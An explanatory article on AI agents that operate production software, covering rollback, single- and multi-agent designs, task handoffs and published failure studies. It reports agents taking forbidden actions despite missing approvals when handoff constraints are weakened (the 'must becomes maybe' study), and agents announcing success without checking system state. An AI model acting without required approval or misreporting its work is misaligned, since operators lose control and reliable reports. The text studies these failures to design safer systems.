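# AI agents that run software systems: delegation, conflicting changes and failed rollbacks

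## Software operations, agents and rollback: the basic terms

AI agents that run software systems are programs, built around a large language model, that monitor live software, look for the cause when it fails and in some cases repair it. Until recently, people did this work with the help of scripts that carry out fixed steps. An agent's model instead chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Engineers call the system that real users depend on "production", as distinct from the test copies they experiment on. Mistakes in production are more serious than mistakes in a test copy because they can stop customers from paying, so companies face the question of how to undo an agent's changes almost as soon as they let it make any.

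### What operations teams do

Most of the people who keep production software running work in DevOps or site reliability engineering (SRE). DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software also release and run it. SRE is a separate job for engineers who specialise in keeping large systems available. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's use of AI in operations, traces SRE to Google more than two decades ago. The daily work is much the same in DevOps and SRE.

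Some of that work is deploying changes, which means putting new versions or settings into production. Careful teams do this gradually. In a canary release, for example, they send a small share of traffic to the new version before everyone receives it. This limits the blast radius, which is how much of the system one action can damage.

The teams also watch what they have deployed. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as memory use or the share of requests that fail. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run, and a trace follows a single request through the system. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) write in *SREGym*, a collection of practice incidents for testing agents, that this work differs from programming because an engineer has to piece together evidence from all of these sources and learns whether a repair works only by making it on the running system.

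When something breaks, the team has an incident. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a group of agents built to handle incidents, divides the response into four tasks: detection (establishing that something is failing), localization (finding which part), root-cause analysis (finding out why) and mitigation (stopping the harm). Only mitigation requires changing production, and it often goes ahead before anyone knows the cause. Engineers move work off a bad machine, restart a program or revert the latest change, and investigate later. Much of the appeal of rollback is that a team can return to the previous version without knowing what is wrong with the new one.

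### Kubernetes and the hotel-booking cluster

Large applications usually consist of many small services spread over a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes is the standard software for managing clusters. Each service starts from a container image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. A deployment is a record of which image a service should run and how many copies of the service there should be.

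To change a service, an engineer edits this record rather than the running copies. The record describes the desired state. Programs called controllers repeatedly compare it with the actual state and correct any difference, a process usually called reconciliation. If the record asks for three copies and one crashes, a controller starts another. If someone changes the image in the record, a controller replaces the old copies with new ones, which engineers call a rollout.

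Controllers cannot distinguish a good record from a bad one, so they roll out a broken image as readily as a working one. But the same mechanism makes many mistakes easy to reverse. Chen and colleagues use it in their system, where software saves the state of each resource before an agent changes it. To undo the change, the software restores the saved state, and the controllers then update the running system to match.

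For example, a hotel-booking site might run on such a cluster. A faulty rollout has left three of its deployments on the wrong image: `geo`, which finds hotels near a place; `profile`, which supplies hotel details; and `reservation`, which takes bookings. A company asks its agents to detect, diagnose and repair the fault.

The case comes from an experiment in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a live Kubernetes cluster and a repair task from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's collection of test incidents. The service names match those of Hotel Reservation, a demonstration application that researchers often use for such tests. The task does not list the affected deployments, so the agent has to search the cluster for every service on a wrong image and restore the right one. This is fairly easy for one agent working alone, but Lyu and colleagues chose it to study what happens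 when a second agent is changing the same cluster.

### Tool calls, orchestrators and specialist agents

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM agent as a language model combined with surrounding software, such as tools and memory, that allows it to carry out tasks autonomously. The two parts work in a loop. The model receives its instructions and writes a request, such as a command to run. The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is complete or when the loop reaches a limit the designers set.

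Each of these requests is a tool call, and an agent has no other way to observe or change anything outside itself. In the hotel cluster, the first tool call might be `kubectl get deployments`, with options that show the images (`kubectl` is the command-line tool for Kubernetes). The model finds three wrong images in the resulting list. Three more calls set the right images, and a last one lists the deployments again to check the changes.

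A read, such as a call that lists deployments, leaves the system unchanged, while a write, such as a call that sets an image, changes it. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to the company's Azure SRE Agent, gives an example of each. The command `az webapp list` shows a customer's web applications and runs without approval, while `az webapp restart` restarts one and, in the agent's more cautious setting, needs a person's approval. Many safety measures for these agents start from this distinction. A dry run shows what a write would do without carrying it out.

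Reads can still cause problems. Lyu and colleagues explain that the result of a read stays unchanged in the agent's working text. If someone changes the image of `geo` a minute later, the agent keeps using the old value until it reads again or is notified of the change.

A company can give the whole job to one agent or divide it among several. If it divides the job, an orchestrator splits the work into subtasks, assigns them to specialist agents and combines the results. Each specialist handles one kind of subtask and has the tools for it. Delegation means giving another agent a subtask together with the authority to carry it out, and the handoff is the information passed along when a task moves from one agent to another. On the hotel cluster, a detection agent might find that bookings are failing, and a diagnosis agent might trace this to three wrong images. A repair agent would then need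 at least the names of the three deployments and the image each should be running. Reid and colleagues note that specialists in such an arrangement generally do not see the whole task, so a mistake by the orchestrator affects everything downstream.

An orchestrator can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. In STRATUS, Chen and colleagues use a program with fixed rules to decide which of four agents runs next. The agents handle detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undoing. All four can run read commands, but only the mitigation and undo agents can also run write commands.

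The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard that agents use to discover and call tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is one they use to exchange messages and work together. Clark and colleagues, for instance, use MCP servers to offer metrics, logs, traces and `kubectl` commands to the agents they test, so any agent that supports MCP can take the test.

### Rollback, backups, compensation and fix-forward

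Rollback means returning a system, or part of it, to an earlier recorded state or version. On the hotel cluster, it means setting `geo`, `profile` and `reservation` back to the images they ran before the faulty rollout. *Recover from failed changes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, recommends having a rollback plan before approving any change and warns that not all changes are reversible. Some teams keep the old version running beside the new one until they trust the new version. They can then send traffic back to the old version, which Microsoft calls falling back and considers more practical than rolling back.

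Restoring an old version of a program does not restore its data. Suppose the faulty `reservation` service wrote wrong dates into the booking database for an hour before anyone noticed. The old image will start normally but read the wrong dates. The team may have to restore a backup, a copy of the data from before the damage, and will lose any good bookings made after that copy unless it can recover them some other way. This is possible only if a backup already exists. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes a whole database. Nothing is left afterward from which to rebuild the contents, so their tool saves the database's structure and rows immediately before the command runs.

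Some effects reach outside the company's systems, where restoring the cluster to an earlier state cannot undo them. If the faulty service charged a guest twice, the company has to issue a refund. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one when exact restoration is impossible. Lyu and colleagues count payments and outgoing email among the few operations that no prepared command can reverse. They use "compensation" more broadly, for any stored inverse action, even one that restores a Kubernetes record exactly. The narrow sense is more useful for an operator, who needs to know whether the old state will return.

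Fix-forward means repairing a fault with a new change instead of returning to an old version. For example, if the faulty images also contain last week's security patch, going back would remove both the fault and the patch, so the team builds and deploys a corrected image. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fix-forward to become more common as AI speeds up programming, because dozens of unrelated changes may have gone out since the last good version. They also want AI to write the repairs. The drawback is that a fix-forward puts new code into production during an incident, whereas a rollback returns to code that has already run there.

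### Agents in use in 2026

AWS DevOps Agent, which AWS (2026) made generally available on 31 March, shows the change most clearly. It began as an advisory tool, and AWS recommended giving it read-only permissions. In July, Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* described an agent that read logs and network settings and then presented a plan for people to review. On 25 August, AWS let the agent create and modify resources when an operator asks it to, according to *What's new*, AWS's log of changes to the product. Customers have to switch this on, and an operator has to approve each change.

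Three days later, Takayama (2026) published a trial with two staged faults in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. In one, Takayama deleted the rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included restoring the rule, but the product blocked that step because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the other, the fault was in a network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route, after which the application recovered. AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent. According to the 2 December entries in AWS's *Document history*, AWS also added specialist agents that take questions about networking or costs from the main agent, and repair plans that an operator can run one stage at a time, stop or roll back.

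Microsoft lets customers set its Azure SRE Agent to be read-only, to propose changes and wait for approval, or to make changes without asking. The agent never runs delete commands in any mode.

Google's AI Operator is an internal system that responds first when an alert arrives. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it makes repairs without approval in minor incidents but needs a person's agreement for critical operations, so it works at two different levels of Google's own scale of autonomy. It can also start specialist sub-agents for difficult cases. It has run on thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no success rate for its repairs. The paper reports measured gains only for tools that advise engineers and take no action themselves. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written guess at the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

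Figures from elsewhere mostly come from sellers and their customers. AWS features a university that resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of two hours, but this was one incident and the two hours was only an estimate. Research has not yet supplied independent figures. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published studies, found that the evidence for practices such as checking an agent's actions against the live system, or making them reversible, comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. The boldest claim for agents acting alone is in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, where Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of the operations company Komodor, says its product resolves "something like 30%" of cases without help and only notifies a person afterwards. He did not say how often the product acts alone and gets it wrong.

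## Whether to use one agent or several, and how to arrange them

A company can give a system like the hotel-booking cluster to one agent, or it can divide the work among several in one of four basic ways. These differ mainly in what chooses the next step. In a fixed sequence, the designers set the order in advance. In a state machine, an ordinary program uses fixed rules to choose the next stage from a list. An orchestrator model chooses each step as the work goes on and can create agents for new subtasks. Peers have no leader and decide the next step among themselves.

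| Arrangement | What chooses the next step | What can write to production | What happens if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent's model | That agent | The agent builds on its own mistake until a check or a person stops it |
| Fixed sequence | The designers, in advance | Usually only the agent at the repair stage | An unusual incident goes through steps that do not suit it |
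| State machine | A program with fixed rules | Only agents in stages where the rules allow writes | The program makes the same wrong move every time until someone corrects the rule |
| Orchestrator model | The orchestrator, as results arrive | Any specialist that has write tools | Specialists do the wrong subtasks, or a necessary subtask goes to nobody |
| Peers | Each agent, or the group by discussion or vote | Often several agents | The group agrees on a wrong answer, or its members make conflicting changes |

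Real systems mix these arrangements. In *AOI* (2026), a system for diagnosing cloud faults, a coordinating agent called the Observer keeps a queue of diagnostic tasks. After each result, it sends either a Probe, which can only read, or an Executor, which handles all changes. A model therefore chooses the next step, but the designers decided in advance which agent can make changes.

### Fixed roles in two operations systems

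In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works in Microsoft's Azure networking division, describes four agents that repair network equipment at a large cloud provider. The agents work roughly in a fixed sequence. The intake agent classifies the incident, adds background such as the layout of the network, and decides whether the system should attempt a repair. The planning agent picks the most likely cause and writes a plan that includes signs of success and reasons to stop. The execution agent obtains the locks and permissions it needs, records the current state of the equipment, and makes the changes one at a time. The verification agent runs health checks, keeps monitoring for a set period, and triggers a rollback if the checks fail. If any agent does not respond in time, the software passes the incident to a person.

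STRATUS, the state machine from the previous section, divides the work differently. Its diagnosis agent looks for the faulty part and the cause, and its mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair. The undo agent runs only if a repair has to be reversed. At present it works mechanically through a list of recorded changes, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is "arguably not intelligent". They kept it separate so that they could give it more judgement later. STRATUS has no separate verification agent, so the mitigation agent assesses its own repair with health checks, such as whether the alert has cleared and whether user requests succeed.

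Chen and colleagues give three reasons for using several agents: each has a clear role, engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest, and safety is easier to reason about. The safety reason is the most concrete, because the detection and diagnosis agents have no write access and so cannot damage the cluster directly. They can still mislead the mitigation agent, which does have write access. If the detection agent names the wrong location, the mitigation agent may try to repair a healthy service. To limit this, STRATUS can discard earlier agents' reasoning before it tries again.

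The same researchers rejected debate, in which agents criticise each other's answers over several rounds. In their experience, debate does not suit work that requires both careful reasoning about safety and a quick response. They did not test this by comparing debate with the arrangement they chose, though later studies of debate support their choice.

Neither system shows that dividing the work makes repairs more successful. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds, but gives no counts and no comparison with a single agent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found that, across the field, every report from production came from the operator that had built the agents, and nobody had independently replicated the results. STRATUS solved only two of 13 practice repairs when it had a single attempt at each, while three other agents using the same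 model solved between three and six. It overtook them by undoing failed repairs and trying again.

### A trial of one agent against three

Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, compared the two approaches on a single invented incident. Version 2.4.0 of a login service had just gone live, and 45% of login requests were failing. The right response was to roll back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connection settings.

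The trial compared two setups. In the first, the model gave the cause, the repair and the risks in response to a single prompt. In the second, it gave them in response to three prompts in turn, with each answer fed into the next prompt, and an ordinary program combined the results. Each setup ran 116 times. The trial's advertised total of 348 runs includes another 116 that simulated a person reading dashboards and used no model.

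A program scored each recommendation from 0 to 1, with 40% of the score for feasibility, 30% for specific details such as a version number or an exact command, and 30% for words shared with a reference answer. The three agents scored 0.692 every time, and the single agent averaged 0.403. Drammeh counted anything above 0.5 as actionable. The three agents met that threshold in all 116 runs and the single agent in two of 115, after Drammeh excluded one run that had hung for over an hour. Both setups took about 40 seconds.

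The comparison was not fair to the single agent. The reference answer contains the old version's number, but in the prompts that Drammeh printed, only the three-agent side receives it. That side's planning agent is also told to include version numbers, which the scoring rewards, while the single agent is told only to give specific commands. The identical scores are odd too. The scoring is coarse enough for differently worded answers to tie, but the model's wording was partly random, so 116 ties in a row would be surprising. Drammeh credits the orchestration but did not test that explanation.

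The trial used TinyLlama, which has about 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than models used for real operations work. Provided both sides receive the same information, a trial with a model this small can show that short, separate prompts help when a model struggles with a long one, but not that a capable model needs the same help. Drammeh expects the gap may narrow with larger models. Each "agent" was also a single model call without tools, so the trial measured written advice, not whether three agents would investigate or repair a live system better than one.

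### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a much broader study from Google and MIT, compared one agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using nine models, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and roughly the same total computation, so the agents in a group had to divide among themselves the computation that a single agent could use alone.

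The table gives average success rates on three of the task sets. The last column is the study's measure of how errors spread, scaled so that a single agent scores 1.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Fixing software bugs | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined at the end | about 55% | 17.0% | 44.4% | 17.2 |
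| Peers that debate | 60.9% | 33.2% | 49.4% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 63.1% | 28.2% | 50.6% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator whose specialists also talk to each other | 60.4% | 34.6% | 51.1% | 5.1 |

The financial tasks are easy to divide among agents working in parallel. One can read a company's official filings while another reads news about regulation and a third studies the company's operations. With an orchestrator combining their findings, the agents' success was 80.8% higher than a single agent's.

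In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The orchestrator split this into three jobs and gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up computation that the group needed for the task. All four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

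The task set closest to operations work consists of command-line tasks, including system administration. On these tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, separate agents 35.0%, and a group with an orchestrator 27.8%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 of these tasks for each combination, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The error figure of 17.2 is an estimate, drawn from records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, and does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, groups had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of one agent. The ranking is still informative. Separate agents did worst because nothing checked their outputs before a program joined them, whereas an orchestrator could compare its specialists' answers and catch some mistakes. However, once the researchers accounted for other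 differences between the arrangements, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict success.

### A later test with customers and a live database

The scaling study also produced a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But the statistical effect behind the threshold did not hold in a stricter test that accounted for similarities among results from the same task set, and Kim and colleagues offer the rule only as practical guidance.

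Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Customer service is quite different from running a cluster, but in both, agents change live records under a company's rules. The group of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the changes and an adviser on company policy. It could generate about four times as much text as a single agent normally needed.

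The group of agents did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 pairings in the main analysis, it lost by an average of 28 percentage points. In the two pairings clearly below the 45% threshold, where the rule predicts a benefit from using a group, it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit on its computation, the group at best matched the single agent, and it generated 5.5 times as much text. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which would be the main safety benefit a company might hope for.

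Part of the trouble was that this group's orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only 25% of its 2,744 orders to change a record went through exactly as written, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. Some orders named tools that did not exist. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through, but they did not repeat the main experiment. The group might therefore have lost by less if its orchestrator had seen the definitions.

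### More agents or more computation

A group of agents usually makes more model calls than one agent, so it may succeed more often just because it gets more tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies for this effect. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take the most common answer.

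In one of the nine studies, debate among five agents lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. A simple vote among the agents before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after it. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, so the debate would look beneficial if it were compared only with a single answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, *a* the chance that the discussion corrects a wrong agent, and *b* the chance that it misleads a right one. The round changes the share of right agents by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose discussion corrects 20% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. The threshold is then two-thirds, and a group that starts with 80% of its agents right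 has only 76% right after one round. Discussion can therefore make a group of good agents less accurate even when it is more likely to correct a wrong agent than to mislead a right one.

Voting works for questions with a definite answer, such as which service is faulty, but not for repairs, because a company cannot let five agents each change the production cluster and then vote on the result.

There is also a theoretical argument for using one agent, given in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). The messages (*M*) that a group of agents writes from everything a single agent can see (*C*) cannot hold more information about the right answer (*Y*) than *C* does, or *I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*). For instance, a summary of a log can leave out the crucial line but cannot add a clue that was not in the log.

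The argument assumes that one agent can take in all the evidence and use it well. If a large cluster produces more logs than one model can read reliably, it makes sense to split them among several agents. This is consistent with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that discussion can add information only if the agents hold different evidence. But holding different evidence doesn't guarantee that discussion will help. In an experiment where each agent held part of the evidence for a four-choice question, the debating agents scored worse than random guessing.

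### The orchestrator as a bottleneck

Specialists see only their own subtasks, so they usually cannot recognise or correct the mistake when an orchestrator splits the job badly, chooses the wrong specialist or handles a complicated case poorly. Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, call this a system-wide bottleneck.

Suppose the orchestrator on the hotel cluster asks for repairs to `geo` and `reservation` but overlooks `profile`. Two repair agents set the right images and report success. The orchestrator combines their reports and declares the incident over while `profile` is still running the wrong image. More repair agents would not help, but a final check that lists every deployment would find the fault, provided it does not rely on the orchestrator's list.

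Mistakes by lower-level agents can also spread, because agents often accept each other's output without question. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000.

This argument is based on how such systems work, and the authors did not measure how often it happens. The scaling study gives reasons not to overstate it. Of the four kinds of group, the one with an orchestrator amplified errors the least. The orchestrator also reduced one common mistake, losing track of facts established earlier, from 15.8–25.2% of cases to 8.3%. In a separate test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that strong specialists under a weak orchestrator did better than weak specialists under a strong one, with models from all three companies tested. An orchestrator can catch its specialists'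 mistakes, but something outside it needs to check for the mistakes it makes itself.

### Choosing an arrangement

The evidence supports starting with one agent. A company should add others only if parts of the job can be done at the same time, and if a group beats the single agent on the company's own past incidents using the same amount of computation. In operations, the work most likely to meet both conditions is reading evidence from many services at once. Repairs are usually sequential, so one agent should make them. No study has yet tested this rule on live incidents, so the company needs its own comparison.

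A company may also separate diagnosis from repair to limit access. A diagnostic agent without write tools cannot delete anything, and this benefit holds even if several agents find no more faults than one. A state machine is the more cautious way to connect the stages when they are known in advance, because engineers can read and test its rules before an incident. An orchestrator model is more flexible when nobody can predict which specialists an incident will need. The studies here do not compare the two on the same incidents.

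One agent is enough to fix the three wrong images on the hotel cluster, because the whole job takes only five tool calls. If bookings were failing and the cause could be in any of hundreds of services, several read-only agents could each search some of the services and report to a single agent that makes the repair.

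## Handing over a task and the permissions that go with it

If read-only agents find the wrong images on the hotel cluster, the agent that makes the repair needs a description of the task from them and permission to change the cluster. The description can be misleading even when the permissions are suitable, and an agent with an accurate description can still have far more permission than the task requires.

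### What a handoff should contain

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on their work with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. They recommend that a handoff include the goal, the resources in scope, the constraints, the versions of any procedures that apply, references to the evidence, the observations already made and the questions still open. They also recommend that the orchestrator's software store the test for whether the task is complete outside any agent's conversation, so that the test remains available if another agent takes over. They do not report a trial of these recommendations.

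Here is a bad handoff to the repair agent on the hotel cluster:

> Bookings are failing because of this morning's rollout. Roll back `geo`, `profile` and `reservation` to the previous version. Payments still has to confirm that no card charges are in progress, but that is a formality. Report when finished.

The repair agent would probably run `kubectl rollout undo` on each deployment, which returns it to the version before its latest change. This works for `profile`. But if an engineer repaired `geo` ten minutes earlier, the previous version is the faulty one, and the agent restores it. The agent then restarts `reservation` in the middle of some card payments, and a few guests may pay twice. All three commands finish without an error, so the agent reports success.

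A good handoff for the same job might contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Guests can make bookings again. |
| Resources in scope | The deployments `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`. Change nothing else. |
| Constraints | STOP: do not change `reservation` until the payments engineer on duty confirms that no card charges are in progress. Until then, repair the others and wait. |
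| Evidence | Bookings began to fail at 10:05, just after the rollout of `hotel:41`. The saved list of deployments from 10:08 shows that image on all three. |
| Steps already done | An engineer set `geo` back to `hotel:40` at 10:10. |
| Open questions | The rollout is the likely cause, but nobody has checked the database. |
| Test for completion | A new list of all deployments shows none on `hotel:41`, and a test booking succeeds. |

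With this handoff, the agent lists the deployments, sees that `geo` is already right and leaves it alone. It sets `profile` to `hotel:40` and asks the payments engineer about `reservation`. After the engineer confirms, it repairs `reservation`, lists all the deployments again and makes a test booking. If the booking fails, the agent checks the database next. If the list shows a fourth service on the wrong image, the agent reports it instead of changing it, because that service is out of scope.

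The repair agent also has to report its results. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system in which one agent directs others that control a robot, an agent returning from a task reports the outcome, the reason for it, any choices it revised and any problems it left unresolved. The detailed history stays with the agent that did the work, which keeps the main agent's text short. On the hotel cluster, a useful report would be that `profile` is repaired and `reservation` is unchanged because the payments engineer has not replied.

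Leaving a small detail out of a handover can matter as much as leaving out a constraint. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, describes an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 that asked a coding agent to write a program for reviewing documents. The orchestrator didn't mention that each document would be in a field named `file_data`. The coding agent's program looked for `content`, `data` or `b64` instead, so it never read the document. The coding agent could see only the orchestrator's requests and any files in their shared workspace. A single agent doing the whole job would have read the field name from the task's own file. When exact names matter, giving the receiving agent the original file is therefore safer than describing it.

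### Constraints that turn into advice

The bad handoff mentions the payments check but calls it a formality, so the agent has no reason to wait. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of change using invented office tasks, such as sending a document to a supplier before the security team has approved it. One model call reviewed the case, another wrote the handoff and a third chose an action. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer correctly identified the missing approval.

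The acting agent never took a forbidden action when the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding unchanged. When the handoff left the next agent to resolve the missing approval, the finding was weakened in 76.7% of handoffs, and the acting agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. A simulated chain of summaries weakened more of the findings (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of runs.

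The researchers then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened. Without repairs, the acting agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero once they restored an explicit stop, the condition that would lift it, the person who could lift it and a safe alternative. The explicit stop mattered most. In a related comparison, adding it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. An agent can know that an approval is missing and still go ahead, which is why the constraint in the good handoff begins with the word "STOP".

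These rates do not show how often live systems fail. Sun and colleagues had the models write handoffs under pressures such as a deadline, and they told the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to treat mere caveats as a reason to stop. Results varied greatly by model. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened the finding in 2.9% of its 68 runs and never chose a forbidden action. With extended reasoning, both rates were 17.6%. For DS-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, the rates were 70.4% for weakening the finding and 43.1% for choosing a forbidden action.

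Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were as weak as before. But this protects only the agent that checks. Any later agent that receives the same text has the same problem, so a company has good reason to use both remedies.

### Wrong diagnoses, misplaced subtasks and unchecked success

A guess can be passed on as a fact in the same way. The diagnosis agent may have found only that bookings began to fail shortly after a rollout, but the bad handoff gives the rollout as the cause. If the real cause is a full database disk, the repair agent will roll back three healthy services and bookings will still fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a forecasting task, where agents working in a fixed sequence settled on a confident probability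 without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

Du and colleagues point out that when several agents repeat the same interpretation of a single log entry, they add no independent evidence for it. They also want agents to record whether a search found nothing or could not run. An empty error log does not show that a system is healthy if the program that collects the errors has stopped. The receiving agent can check these things only if the handoff marks the diagnosis as a hypothesis and includes the location of the evidence.

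Subtasks can also go missing, as the repair of `profile` did in the previous section, or get done twice. For example, the repair agent may make a change but its report gets lost, so the orchestrator orders the change again. Setting an image to `hotel:40` twice does no harm, but undoing the latest rollout twice can restore the fault, and issuing a refund twice costs money. Du and colleagues recommend keeping a lasting record of each task and checking what has happened before repeating an order.

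Agents often report success just because a command finished. When `kubectl` accepts a new image, Kubernetes has stored the new record, but the cluster may still be unable to download the image or start the program. Du and colleagues therefore want the orchestrator to accept work based on evidence from the service itself, such as a successful booking, rather than the agent's report.

### How often these failures occur

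In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues counted failures in groups of agents. Six experts first read about 150 records of such groups at work, averaging over 15,000 lines each, without a list of failures to look for. From the experts' notes, the researchers built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types of failure in three categories.

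Three experts then labelled small sets of records independently and revised the definitions until they agreed. Their final agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of 1,642 records from seven systems, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
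| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares of the 14 types add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs. An agent withheld information in only 0.85% of failures and ignored another agent's input in 1.9%. This does not prove that handoffs rarely fail, because different causes can look alike in the records, as Cemri and colleagues warn. For example, an agent that never received a constraint may appear to have ignored its instructions. Some of the most common types, such as repeating steps, can also affect an agent working alone, so the shares do not measure the harm done by dividing the work. The tasks were programming, mathematics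 and general questions, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

A follow-up by Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to newer models on tasks closer to operations. It covered 310 attempts by single agents to diagnose simulated Kubernetes incidents. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 types of failure, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest.

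Wrong checking was the best predictor of failure across all three models, and it was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Agents often announced success without checking the state of the system. However, Sebin and colleagues also list wrong checking among the problems a run can have and still succeed, which makes the finding less clear. Repetition was mostly harmless and occurred in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Engineers also measure the same thing repeatedly to see whether a service is recovering.

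Two studies from October 2026 again examined groups of agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* studied agents that each keep private information. It added failure types such as "delegation without integration", whose closest match in MAST is ignoring another agent's input. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses occur in discussions that reach a correct one. Neither study shows how often handoffs fail during live incidents.

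### Chains of errors and what a checker adds

Suppose detection, diagnosis and repair are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are then right in about 73% of incidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ten such steps would all be right in about 35%. For all three steps to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

Errors in a real chain are unlikely to be independent. The chain can be right as often as 90% of the time if all three agents fail on the same difficult incidents, but only 70% of the time if their errors never coincide, so the 73% figure is close to the worst case for three steps. That figure also assumes that no agent notices and corrects an earlier mistake, and a good handoff makes such corrections more likely.

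A checker at the end of the chain can catch some wrong results. In the independent case, 27.1% of incidents end with a mistake somewhere in the chain. A checker that catches 80% of these leaves undetected mistakes in 5.4% of all incidents. But if it also rejects 10% of the good results, it needlessly holds up another 7.3% of incidents.

The gain depends on what the checker looks at. Cemri and colleagues describe a group of programming agents that approved a chess program because it compiled, although it did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the purpose of the task improved the group's success by 15.6%. On the hotel cluster, checking that the images have changed resembles checking that the code compiles, while a test booking shows whether the repair achieved its purpose.

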